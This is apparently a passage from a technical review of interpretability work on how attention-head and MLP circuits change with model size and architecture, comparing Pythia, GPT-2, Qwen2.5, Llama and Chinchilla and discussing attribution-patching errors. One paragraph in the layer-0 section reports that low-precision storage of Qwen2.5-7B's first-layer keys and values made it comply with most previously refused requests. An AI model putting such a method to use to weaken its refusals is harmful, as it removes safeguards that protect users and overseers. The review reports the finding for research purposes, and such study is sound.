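Across these six models, the total number of heads and MLPs has a correlation of about 0.9 with the number of parameters. A circuit that took up exactly 10% of every model would therefore have the same correlation with model size. So the reported correlations are not evidence that circuits take up a growing or shrinking share of the model, because a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not its slope.

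Pythia-70M has the fewest nodes in its IOI circuit, but Tigges and colleagues say elsewhere that this model does not learn the task. The circuit keeps 80% of almost no ability, so its small size should not count as evidence that smaller models need fewer components.

### Why count and share can move in opposite directions

Haider and colleagues report figures for both count and share. Their method resembles DiffMask+, the search by Chintam and colleagues that learns how far to replace each head's output with its counterfactual value. Haider and colleagues' method does this for whole attention and MLP blocks, individual heads and individual neurons at the same time, with a penalty for every part it keeps. The table gives the number of heads kept for each task, calculated from their layer-by-layer results.

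| Model | Heads in total | Gendered pronouns | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 32 (22%) | 34 (24%) | 9 (6%) |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 64 (5%) | 260 (22%) | 100 (8%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 32 (6%) | 58 (11%) | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 56 (5%) | 92 (9%) | not tested |

From GPT-2 Small to XL, the number of heads in the pronoun circuit doubles from 32 to 64, while the model's total number of heads grows more than eightfold, from 144 to 1,200. The circuit's share of heads therefore falls from 22% to 5%. A researcher could accurately describe the circuit as twice as large or four times as concentrated, depending on whether they used the count or the share.

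Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but only a third as many heads, 128 instead of 384, so a circuit of 40 heads would be 10% of the heads in the smaller model and 31% in the larger one.

Within GPT-2, the share of heads barely falls for IOI and rises slightly for greater-than, unlike the pattern for pronouns. The IOI figure for XL is uncertain because the detailed results list 260 heads in total, while the summary in the text implies about 210, or 18%. Either way, the fall is much smaller than for pronouns. The greater-than result consists of all 25 heads in each of four layers, so the search may have selected whole attention blocks without separating the useful heads from the rest.

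These shares are only roughly comparable because Haider and colleagues chose the penalty strength separately for each task and model, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer heads. To check the method's stability, they repeated the IOI search on Llama-3.2-1B from five random starting points, and it selected very similar heads each time.

### Whether larger models are more redundant

Haider and colleagues compare Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.1-8B and find that they can generally prune the larger model at least as much as the smaller one. They take this to mean that scale adds redundancy and does not require denser circuits. The results for heads are consistent with this, and both Llama models keep a much smaller share of their heads than GPT-2 Small does.

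Although the larger models can do without a greater share of their heads, they depend on a greater share of their MLPs. For gendered pronouns, the search kept 3 of 12 MLPs in GPT-2 Small (25%), 21 of 48 in GPT-2 XL (44%), 10 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B (63%) and 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (59%). It removed 91% of the neurons in the first linear layer of the MLPs in GPT-2 Small, but only 81% in each of the Llama models.

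Redundancy is also only one possible reason a model can lose so many heads. A head that is unnecessary for writing "he" after "Paul" might be a spare copy of one in the circuit, or it might do something unrelated, such as helping the model write computer code. A larger model can do more things, so we expect a smaller share of it to matter for any one task, even without spare copies.

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to remove the circuit and test whether the remaining heads could perform the task without it. Haider and colleagues ran only the opposite test, keeping the circuit and corrupting everything else.

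### The IOI algorithm in GPT-2 Medium

The number of components can change while the algorithm stays the same. IOI is the best task for checking this because an earlier study had already worked out the algorithm in GPT-2 Small. For the example about John and Mary, it runs as follows:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (the "S" stands for "subject") use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
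3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick made an early attempt to find this circuit in a larger model. They searched GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many parameters, and found every type of head from the smaller model's circuit. They had to search again for the individual heads, but the explanation of how the circuit works still applied.

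One type of head behaved differently in the two models. In GPT-2 Small, "negative" mover heads attend to all the names and lower their scores, including the correct name's. In GPT-2 Medium, head 1 in layer 19, the most important head for the result, attends only to the second "John" and lowers only that name's score. Disabling this type of head might improve the smaller model's IOI score but would probably lower the larger model's, so even when a type of head recurs, its effect on the task needs to be tested again.

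Merullo and colleagues also found that GPT-2 Medium uses much of the IOI circuit for another task, in which the model must name the colour of one of three objects listed in the prompt. Of the 32 most important heads for naming the colour, 25 also belonged to the IOI circuit. Removing that circuit would therefore probably damage the model's ability to name colours. The study predates most of the work on larger models, and GPT-2 Medium is small, but the result is an early warning that researchers may find a circuit again in a larger model and still be unable to remove it without damaging other abilities.

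### The IOI algorithm from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges and colleagues tested the same algorithm in the Pythia models with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along its connection to chosen later components. For each step, they measured how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected type:

share = effect of the expected heads / effect of all heads

All effects are absolute values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three heads of the expected types change the logit difference by 1.4, 0.9 and 0.2, and all other heads together change it by 0.5. The expected heads then account for 2.5 of 3.0, or 83%. If a larger model used a different algorithm, this share should fall because other kinds of head would account for more of the total effect.

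The shares generally stayed above 50% in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. These heads include Pythia's copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a repeated name, much like head 1 in layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium. This supports the claim that the algorithm recurs, and Sun and Toneva later reached a similar conclusion with their test of equivalence.

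The test for S-inhibition heads was stricter than the one for induction and duplicate-token heads. An S-inhibition head had to change the name-mover heads' behaviour in three specific ways, while an induction or duplicate-token head only needed an above-average score for that kind of attention, followed by a manual check of its attention pattern. A high share at the induction and duplicate-token step is therefore weaker evidence for the algorithm.

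The individual heads can change during training, even within one model. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 started working as a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Performance on IOI remained stable because other heads could compensate. Knowing that a model needs name-mover heads is therefore more useful than knowing which heads had that role at an earlier checkpoint.

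Pythia-160M is also an exception to the shared algorithm. It detects the repeated name with induction heads alone, while the larger models also use duplicate-token heads. The difference is small but could matter for removal, because disabling the induction heads might stop Pythia-160M from detecting the repeated "John" but leave a larger model with another way to detect it.

In Llama-3.2-1B, Haider and colleagues found late heads that attend to the correct name and raise its score, as name-movers do. They also found heads that attend to the repeated name and lower its score, and called them S-inhibitors. These heads act directly on the output, so they resemble Pythia's copy suppression heads more than its S-inhibition heads. The Llama result therefore supports the last step of the algorithm better than the middle one.

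### Changes in the gendered-pronoun circuit

No comparable test of the algorithm exists for gendered pronouns. Tigges and colleagues instead used Jaccard similarity to measure how much each checkpoint's circuit overlapped with the final one. This measure divides the number of shared components by the number that appear in either circuit. If circuits of 30 and 34 components share 24, the similarity is 24/40, or 0.6. The circuits generally became more like the final version during training, although individual components kept changing.

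The gendered-pronoun circuit changed late in training, after the models had learned the task. The models may have begun to choose pronouns in a new way, or other components may just have taken over the same jobs, as happened with the name-mover heads. The overlap scores are not enough to tell which happened.

It is also unclear which components contribute most. Tigges and colleagues describe the pronoun task as depending mainly on MLPs, with little activity in the attention heads. In GPT-2 Small, Haider and colleagues kept heads in 10 of the 12 layers but MLPs in only three. If the MLPs matter most, counting nodes could understate the growth in larger models, because each MLP counts as one node whether it contains 3,072 neurons, as in Pythia-160M, or 10,240, as in Pythia-2.8B.

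The position of the pronoun heads does not carry over well within the GPT-2 family. In GPT-2 XL, 55 of the 64 heads that Haider and colleagues kept are in layers 13 to 27, at a relative depth of 0.28 to 0.57. About the same relative depth in GPT-2 Small covers layers 3 to 6, which contain only 11 of the 32 heads they kept in that model. The positions match better between the two Llama models, with heads at relative depths of 0.20 to 0.73 in the smaller model and 0.10 to 0.74 in the larger one, but those ranges are too wide to narrow a search much.

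### How far the Pythia results apply to bias

The claim that small models can sometimes inform research on larger ones is reasonable for IOI, where the main steps recur across a seventeenfold range of sizes. But Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they think harder tasks might allow a wider range of algorithms and so show different trends. They also studied only the original training run, not later fine-tuning.

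The limit on difficulty applies to some kinds of bias more than others. Choosing a pronoun for a nurse is about as simple as choosing one for Paul, and even GPT-2 Small shows the stereotype. But a larger model might also infer someone's gender from indirect clues spread over a long text, which a very small model may be unable to do. The small model's circuit could then also appear in the larger model but explain only part of the larger model's bias.

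The limit to one model family is harder to dismiss. The Pythia models share their design and training data, so their results might agree for that reason and not because of a general rule about scale. Sun and Toneva found that the IOI explanations for Pythia and GPT-2 were mostly not equivalent, even though researchers have identified similar types of head in both families. A result that holds from Pythia-160M to Pythia-2.8B may therefore fail in a model of the same size from another family.

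## Pythia against Qwen2.5: model size or attention design

All the Pythia models use the same kind of attention, so comparing them can't show whether attention design affects how concentrated a circuit is. Most newer models use grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one key-value head. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three from Qwen2.5, an Alibaba family that uses GQA, and concludes that attention design predicts concentration more reliably than parameter count does. If that is right, large modern models could be easier to search than older ones of the same size. The two families give very different results, but part of the difference comes from counting a group of heads as one head, and part may come from damage to the whole model.

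### How query heads share keys and values

In standard multi-head attention, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, each head calculates its own query, key and value. GQA keeps a separate query for each head but calculates fewer keys and values. If r query heads share each key-value head, query head i uses the key-value head numbered i / r, rounded down.

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads in each layer, so r is 6. Query heads 0 to 5 share key-value head 0, and query heads 6 to 11 share key-value head 1. This saves memory because the model stores only a sixth as many keys and values for earlier tokens while generating text.

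The six query heads in a group can still do different things because each has its own query, which lets it attend to different tokens, and its own output weights. A researcher can therefore disable just one query head by zeroing its output, whereas zeroing the shared value disables all six.

Venkatesh seems to have zeroed the shared values. The paper refers to "value zeroing" and notes that ablating one key-value head disrupts all the query heads that share it. The lists of top heads also fit this, because testing any query head in such a group would then remove the same value. The five highest-scoring heads for indirect object identification (IOI) in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all use the same key-value head. The top five in each of the other two Qwen models also belong to a single group.

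### Counting heads to 80% damage

For IOI, the greedy procedure has four steps:

1. Remove each head separately and measure how far the logit difference between the two names falls, using 20 sentences.
2. Rank the heads by the size of the fall.
3. Remove the heads cumulatively, strongest first, and measure the logit difference on a set of 500 sentences.
4. Count the heads removed by the time the logit difference has lost 80% of its original value.

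Pythia-1.4B, for example, starts with a logit difference of 0.408, so the count stops when the difference falls below 0.082. Removing the top head lowers it by 0.231, and also removing the second brings it below the threshold.

Venkatesh also tested induction and factual recall. The induction prompts are random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A then appears again, so the model should predict B. The factual prompts, such as "The capital of France is", come from a set of 493 facts with one-token answers. Venkatesh tested each model on the facts it answered correctly, and again on the facts that all three models in its family answered correctly. The last four columns of the table give the number of ablations needed for 80% damage.

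| Model | Query heads | Key-value heads | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts its family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 48 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 56 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 112 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

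Every Qwen count is lower than the Pythia count at a similar size. Size has no consistent effect on the count within either family. From Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, for example, the count rises for induction and for the shared facts but falls from 36 to 4 for the facts each model knew.

### The same results as a share of the model

If each ablation in a Qwen model removes a key-value head, the Qwen and Pythia counts are in different units. One ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B would then disable six of the model's 336 query heads, or 1.8%. The same share of Pythia-1.4B would be about seven heads, more than the two that model needed for IOI. The next table gives the ablations as a share of all the units Venkatesh could have removed.

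| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Induction | 5.7% | up to 10.7% | 2.7% | up to 5.4% |
| Facts the model knew | 9.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Facts its family knew | 13.0% | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.9% |

On this measure, Pythia's IOI circuit is more concentrated than Qwen's at both sizes. The induction shares for Qwen are upper limits because some of the six ablations could have zeroed the same key-value head twice. Factual recall still looks much more concentrated in Qwen, except on the facts that Pythia-6.9B predicted correctly.

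Both ways of counting are valid, but they measure different things. A developer who can only delete key-value heads needs to make only one deletion in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which also removes six query heads. To test whether the circuit itself is smaller, Venkatesh would need to zero the output of one query head at a time in both families, or remove groups of six heads from a single layer in Pythia.

### How reliable the counts are

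The IOI results depend on a weak preference for the correct name. A logit difference of 0.408 means that Pythia-1.4B gave the correct name only about 1.5 times the probability of the other name. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) used different IOI prompts and measured a difference of 4.00 in the slightly smaller Pythia 1B, a ratio of about 55. A modest disturbance can remove 80% of a preference as small as Pythia-1.4B's.

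The ranking of individual heads is also uncertain. An earlier analysis, listed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), identified four name-mover heads in Pythia-160M, and none of them is among Venkatesh's top five. Some of those five could have other roles in the circuit, but a ranking based on 20 sentences could also be noisy. For the top head in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ranking test gives a drop of 0.772, while a separate check implies a drop of 0.535.

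For induction, the scores measure how strongly each head attends to the token after the first A, not how much removing the head harms the prediction. A head can attend strongly to that token and still contribute little to the prediction, so some of the 22 and 28 heads removed from the larger Pythia models may have had little effect.

Other searches found smaller induction circuits in Pythia. In an earlier paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu reports that removing three heads from Pythia 1B lowered its accuracy on a similar task by 94%, and removing six lowered it by 99%. In OLMo 1B, which is from another family but also uses standard multi-head attention, removing two was enough. Pythia had predicted the right token only 4% of the time before the removals and OLMo only 1%, so the drops are small in absolute terms. Even so, two to six heads is the same range that Venkatesh reports for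 Qwen, although Pythia and OLMo don't share keys and values between heads.

Venkatesh reports no measurable induction circuit in Pythia-160M. Xu removed two heads from that model, head 0 in layer 5 and head 2 in layer 8, and its accuracy fell from 4.7% to 0.05%. Both heads are among the five strongest induction heads that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lists for the model. In Venkatesh's test, Pythia-160M gave the right token about 2,000 times less probability on average than random guessing would. That suggests a problem with the test or the prompts more than a missing circuit. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* offers Venkatesh some support, since removing the top five heads never abolished induction in the models it covers.

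The factual-recall results contain two contradictions:

- The text says that Qwen2.5-0.5B needs eight ablations, while the published table gives one. The text also reports 12.7% accuracy after removing all the attention heads in layers 0 and 4. The model started at about 54%, so this is only 77% damage, which makes a count of one hard to believe.
- For Pythia-6.9B, removing layer 16 caused 100% damage on the 357 facts the model knew, yet no single layer caused more than 30% damage on the 84 shared facts. The 84 facts are part of the 357, so both results can't be true if they measure accuracy in the same way.

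The first contradiction affects one of the paper's main claims, that factual recall in Qwen2.5 goes through a "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The circuit becomes more concentrated above the smallest size if the smallest model needs eight ablations, but changes only in location if that model needs one.

### Where the strongest IOI heads lie

Venkatesh says Pythia's top IOI head moves progressively deeper as the models grow. Its layer number does rise, from 8 to 12 to 16, but the larger models also have more layers.

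| Model | Layer of top head | Relative depth | Mean relative depth of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8 of 0–11 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12 of 0–23 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16 of 0–31 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23 of 0–23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 of 0–27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 0–27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Relative to model depth, Pythia's top head moves earlier between the first two models and then stays in the same place. The average position of the top five heads hardly changes at first and then moves deeper. Neither measure shifts steadily with model size.

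The change in Qwen2.5 is much larger. The top IOI head is in the last layer of the smallest model and the first layer of the other two. For factual recall, the top head moves from layer 4 to layer 0. Venkatesh suggests that above some critical size, GQA circuits reorganise around the earliest attention layer. But only one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is below the proposed threshold, so the shift could instead be a peculiarity of that model.

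### Whether removing layer 0 breaks the task or the whole model

Removing the top key-value head in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-1.5B lowered factual accuracy from about 61% to 1.7%. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 67% to 4.8%, although the paper is inconsistent about whether this came from removing one key-value head or all the attention in layer 0. Drops this large could mean that factual recall depends on a single bottleneck, or that the model no longer processes any text properly.

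The location of the top heads favours the second explanation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 6 of layer 0 is the top head for both IOI and factual recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two tasks have different top heads, but those heads share a key-value head. IOI, such as working out who received a drink, has little in common with factual recall, such as naming the capital of France, so a component that both tasks need is probably doing something more general.

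The first layer has a special role in other models too. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted whole layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic and made their next-token predictions very uncertain, while deleting a middle layer did little harm. They describe the first layer as an extension of the word embeddings. In the bias study of GPT-2 and Llama-2, many of Llama-2's important edges were also in its early layers.

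Lad and colleagues also point out a design difference unrelated to sharing keys and values. In Pythia, attention and the MLP in a layer run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token. In Qwen2.5, as in GPT-2, attention runs first and the MLP's input includes its output. Removing attention from layer 0 therefore changes the first MLP's input in Qwen2.5 but not in Pythia, which could explain some of the contrast between the two families.

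In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) give direct evidence that layer 0 of Qwen2.5-7B matters for an unrelated behaviour, refusing requests. They stored one layer's keys and values at very low precision and left the other layers alone. When they did this to layer 0, the model complied with 68.8% of the requests it had previously refused. The rates were much lower for the most sensitive layers in Mistral-7B (layer 3, 34.2%) and Gemma-2-9B (layer 1, 5.4%). Those two models also use GQA, so the extreme dependence on layer 0 may be peculiar to Qwen. *KVTuner* (2025) likewise found that compressing keys and values caused large errors in the first and last layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on both mathematics problems and ordinary conversations.

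After the ablation, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the wrong name in IOI sentences a higher logit than the right one, with a logit difference of −1.03. General damage could still explain this result. The wrong name appears twice in an IOI sentence and the right name once, so a damaged model that mostly repeats frequent words would also favor the wrong name. A model that had lost all track of the text might be expected to favor neither name, so the result seems to count only against damage that severe.

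As a negative control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage. This shows that zeroing just any head doesn't break IOI, but it is weak evidence about layer 0. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu asked OLMo 1B to continue sequences such as days of the week. Removing five selected heads in layer 0 lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points, and removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 58. The proper control is therefore another key-value head in layer 0. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only one other, and Qwen2.5-7B has three.

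The ablation should also be tested for its effect on perplexity and unrelated tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested how removing one task's circuit affected other tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. When they selected heads and MLPs with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit.

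Mean ablation would be a further check. As *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) explains, a head may mainly add the same constant to every input. Zeroing that head removes a constant that later layers rely on, even if the head carries no information about the prompt.

General damage would also explain why the Qwen circuits looked so stable, since a component that the whole model depends on would rank first for any set of facts. Venkatesh found the same top heads for both sets of facts in Qwen but different ones in the larger Pythia models, and suggests that this stability would help with safety monitoring. The comparison also favored Qwen, because the shared facts made up 70% of those that Qwen2.5-7B knew but only 24% of those that Pythia-6.9B knew.

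### Other differences between the two families

Venkatesh acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effect of attention design from that of training, since Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe. The paper still calls GQA the simplest explanation, but says a proper test would need matched models trained with and without it. It adds that the factual results may not apply to questions that take several steps of reasoning, and that it is unknown whether the pattern holds for safety-relevant behaviour such as deception. The study's three tasks did not include bias or toxicity.

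The prompts also differed. In the factual test, Pythia completed a plain sentence, while Qwen2.5 answered a question. The two families had different sets of shared facts.

Models of similar size with the same attention design can also solve a task differently. Xu compared indirect object identification (IOI) in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which both use standard multi-head attention. Removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 points in Pythia but raised it by 6 in OLMo, where the S-inhibition heads mattered most.

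### Number comparison in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper from the 2026 student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compare several model families that all use GQA. They gave six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and each model answered at least 98% correctly.

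Bhardia and colleagues used activation patching with the two numbers swapped, so the clean and corrupted prompts contained the same words and digits. This is a more specific test than zeroing a value, because anything layer 0 does identically for both prompts cancels out. In the next table, a score of 1 would mean patching one head at the last token fully restored the clean answer.

| Model | Strongest head | Relative depth | Score | Second-highest score |
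|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Layer 17, head 1 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Layer 24, head 5 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 22, head 5 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 18, head 15 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 15, head 4 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 25, head 8 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The strongest heads in the four Qwen models lie in a narrow range about two thirds of the way through. This is one of the better cases of relative depth carrying over between sizes, and it holds across two generations of the family. In Qwen2.5-7B and some other models, Venkatesh found the top heads for IOI and factual recall in layer 0. Layer 0 has only a small effect on number comparison, although one of the stronger connections into head 15 of layer 18 comes from there. This fits the idea that layer 0 supplies general information and later heads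 do the task-specific work.

Bhardia and colleagues plotted the heads' outputs along the two directions in which those outputs varied most. In the Qwen models, prompts with the answers "yes" and "no" formed separate clusters in the output of the strongest heads but not in the input to their layer. Adding more of the main direction to a head's output shifted the model's answer steadily towards "yes" or "no". The heads therefore seem to create the signal and not just pass it on, although a two-dimensional plot could miss a signal already present in the input along other directions.

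The finer structure is less consistent. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, one earlier head feeds both of the strongest heads, which influence separate neurons for "yes" and "no". Bhardia and colleagues say this branching appears in all the Qwen models, but the strongest connections they measured are much weaker in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

In Llama-3-8B, the two answers were already separate two layers before the strongest head, and in Gemma-2-9B they were partly separate about seven layers before it. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models distribute the computation over many components. The scores support this for Gemma, whose top heads are weak and nearly equal, but less well for Llama, whose top head stands out more clearly from the next one than Qwen2.5-7B's does. Bhardia and colleagues did not trace connections in either model because they saw no clear set of heads to start from,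 so their methods could have missed a circuit.

These results make it unlikely that GQA is enough to produce a concentrated circuit. Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-9B both have 16 query heads per layer and two query heads for each key-value head, but the strongest head scores 0.32 in one and 0.08 in the other.

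## Whether attribution scores stay accurate in larger models

Most searches of larger models rank components by a quick estimate of the effect of patching them, because exact patching takes a separate run for each component. If these estimates get less accurate as models grow, a circuit can look more spread out in a larger model even though it has not changed.

Suppose ten heads contribute equally to a bias in both a small and a large model. In the small model, nine of them are in the top ten by estimated score. In the large model, only four are, and the other six rank as low as 60th. A researcher who adds heads from the top until the circuit reproduces 80% of the bias needs eight of the ten. That might take nine heads in the small model and 40 in the large one, so the bias would appear to involve more heads there. Tigges and colleagues added top-ranked edges until they reached 80% of performance,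 so less accurate rankings could explain some of the growth in circuit size they found in larger Pythia models.

### An early test on a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) examines whether tools developed on models like GPT-2 Small work on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since Chinchilla dates from 2022, but later researchers have met many of the same difficulties.

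They studied multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a letter from A to D. The table gives its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when they scored the letter and when they scored the text of the answer. Guessing would give 25%.

| Parameters | Correct letter | Correct text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The smaller models could not match an answer to its letter, even on artificial questions that required no knowledge, so there was no small-model circuit to compare with Chinchilla's.

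Lieberum and colleagues looked for components that affect the answer directly. The final running total is the sum of all the components' outputs, so they could convert each output into logits separately and measure how much it favoured the correct letter over the average of the four letters. This method needs no gradients or extra runs. Thirty-two heads (0.6% of all heads) and 13 MLPs (16% of all MLPs) together accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect.

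To test these components together, the researchers ran Chinchilla on one question but gave the 45 components their values from another. Chinchilla then chose the second question's letter with most of its usual accuracy. Because the other components were still processing the first question, the result shows that the 45 can carry the answer to the output, but not that the model could do without the rest. Lieberum and colleagues point out that this kind of test finds only a cross-section of the circuit. If one head passes the answer to another, patching the later head is enough to change the output, so the test can miss the earlier one.

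They sorted the 32 heads into four rough groups by where they attend:

- correct-letter heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit;
- uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters;
- single-letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whatever the answer is; and
- amplification heads, late in the model, seem to strengthen information that is already there.

Head 18 in layer 24 had a much larger total effect than direct effect. It collects information from the text of the correct answer, and the correct-letter heads use that information to choose a letter. Ranking heads by direct effect therefore understates the importance of heads like this one.

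Lieberum and colleagues only partly explained what the correct-letter heads compute. They could compress each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance, and they guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". Changing the punctuation or dropping the introductory sentence made little difference, which fits this guess. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore respond partly to list position and partly to the particular letters. Similarly, a head that links "nurse" to "she" might do something different with a profession outside the test set.

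### When attribution patching misses an important head

Direct effects leave out whatever a component does through later components. Attribution patching includes these indirect effects, but its estimates can be far too low. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two causes and proposes a correction for each.

Saturated attention is one cause of inaccurate attribution scores. An attention head uses a softmax to turn query-key match scores into attention weights, and the softmax is almost flat when one score is much higher than the others. Suppose the score is 8 for "nurse" and 0 for the only other token. "Nurse" then gets 99.97% of the attention, and the gradient of its weight with respect to its score is only 0.000335. If patching lowers that score to −2, the weight falls to 12%, a drop of 88 percentage points. Attribution patching multiplies the change of −10 by the gradient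 and predicts a drop of 0.3 percentage points.

AtP\* corrects this by recalculating the softmax with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for later steps. In the example, it would find the full drop of 88 points.

The other cause is cancellation between a head's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.60 through an MLP in a later layer, for a total of 0.40. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −0.95, the estimated total is 0.05, and the head falls out of the ranking.

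To catch such heads, AtP\* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the results. With four later layers, blocking the one that contains the MLP gives 1.00 and blocking any other gives 0.05, so the average is 0.29. That is still too low, but high enough for a researcher to notice the head and patch it exactly. Deeper models need more compute because each layer requires its own backward pass.

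### Self-repair after a component is removed

Even exact patching can understate a component's importance, because other components may compensate for the change, an effect called self-repair. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are the best-known example. Suppose one head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and its backup adds 0.1, but the backup adds 1.5 once the main head is removed. If nothing else changes, removing the main head lowers the logit difference by only 0.6, even though that head contributed 2.0.

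| Removed | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Main head | 0.6 |
| Backup head | 0.1 |
| Both | 2.1 |

The two separate effects add up to 0.7, a third of the joint effect. A study that removes one head at a time would rank both heads too low.

A model can compensate for a removed head even without a spare head to replace it. Before calculating the logits, the model rescales its running total to a standard size. Suppose one head contributes 2 to a logit difference of 10. If removing that head also shrinks the running total by 5%, rescaling raises the remaining 8 to 8.4, so the measured fall is 1.6 instead of 2. Heads that suppress an overconfident answer can also compensate by suppressing it less once it weakens.

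In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later parts of the model might weaken logits that are too strong. Patching single components also gave confusing results for particular letters, and they suspected backup behaviour was the cause.

Even an estimate that matched exact patching would have the same problem. If self-repair is stronger in larger models, ablating one head at a time would understate importance more in those models, and their circuits would again look more diffuse than they are. The Chinchilla study covers one model, so it can't show whether this happens. A partial safeguard is to remove the top heads together and then rescore the remaining heads, since a backup head should become more important once the main head is gone.

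### Correcting for curvature in later layers

Attribution patching treats the metric as a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch, and not from the patched component's own activation function. When they corrected only for the curve of a neuron's activation function, the error rose above 750%, which was worse than no correction. Their own method estimates the curvature of the whole remaining network:

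corrected effect = gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change²

Suppose the metric is the cube of an activation, and patching moves the activation from 1 to 2. The true effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The gradient at 1 is 3, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 3. The curvature at 1 is 6, and the correction adds half of it, which raises the estimate to 6. Splitting the change into two half-steps and correcting each gives 6.75. The error falls from 4 to 1 to 0.25. For a component with many entries, the same correction needs one extra backward pass per step.

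The size of the correction also helps identify unreliable scores. Zhang and Wang divide it by the original estimate, which gives 3/3 = 1 in the example, and suggest correcting components whose ratio is above about 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 11 in layer 4, which helps to detect the repeated name in indirect object identification (IOI). Exact patching gives this head an effect of 0.765 and ranks it seventh of 144. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a search for the top 20 heads would miss it. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

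The correction can fail if the patch changes the activations too much. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in Pythia-410M, the correction raised the error on the five most important attention heads from 22% to 47%. Using five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

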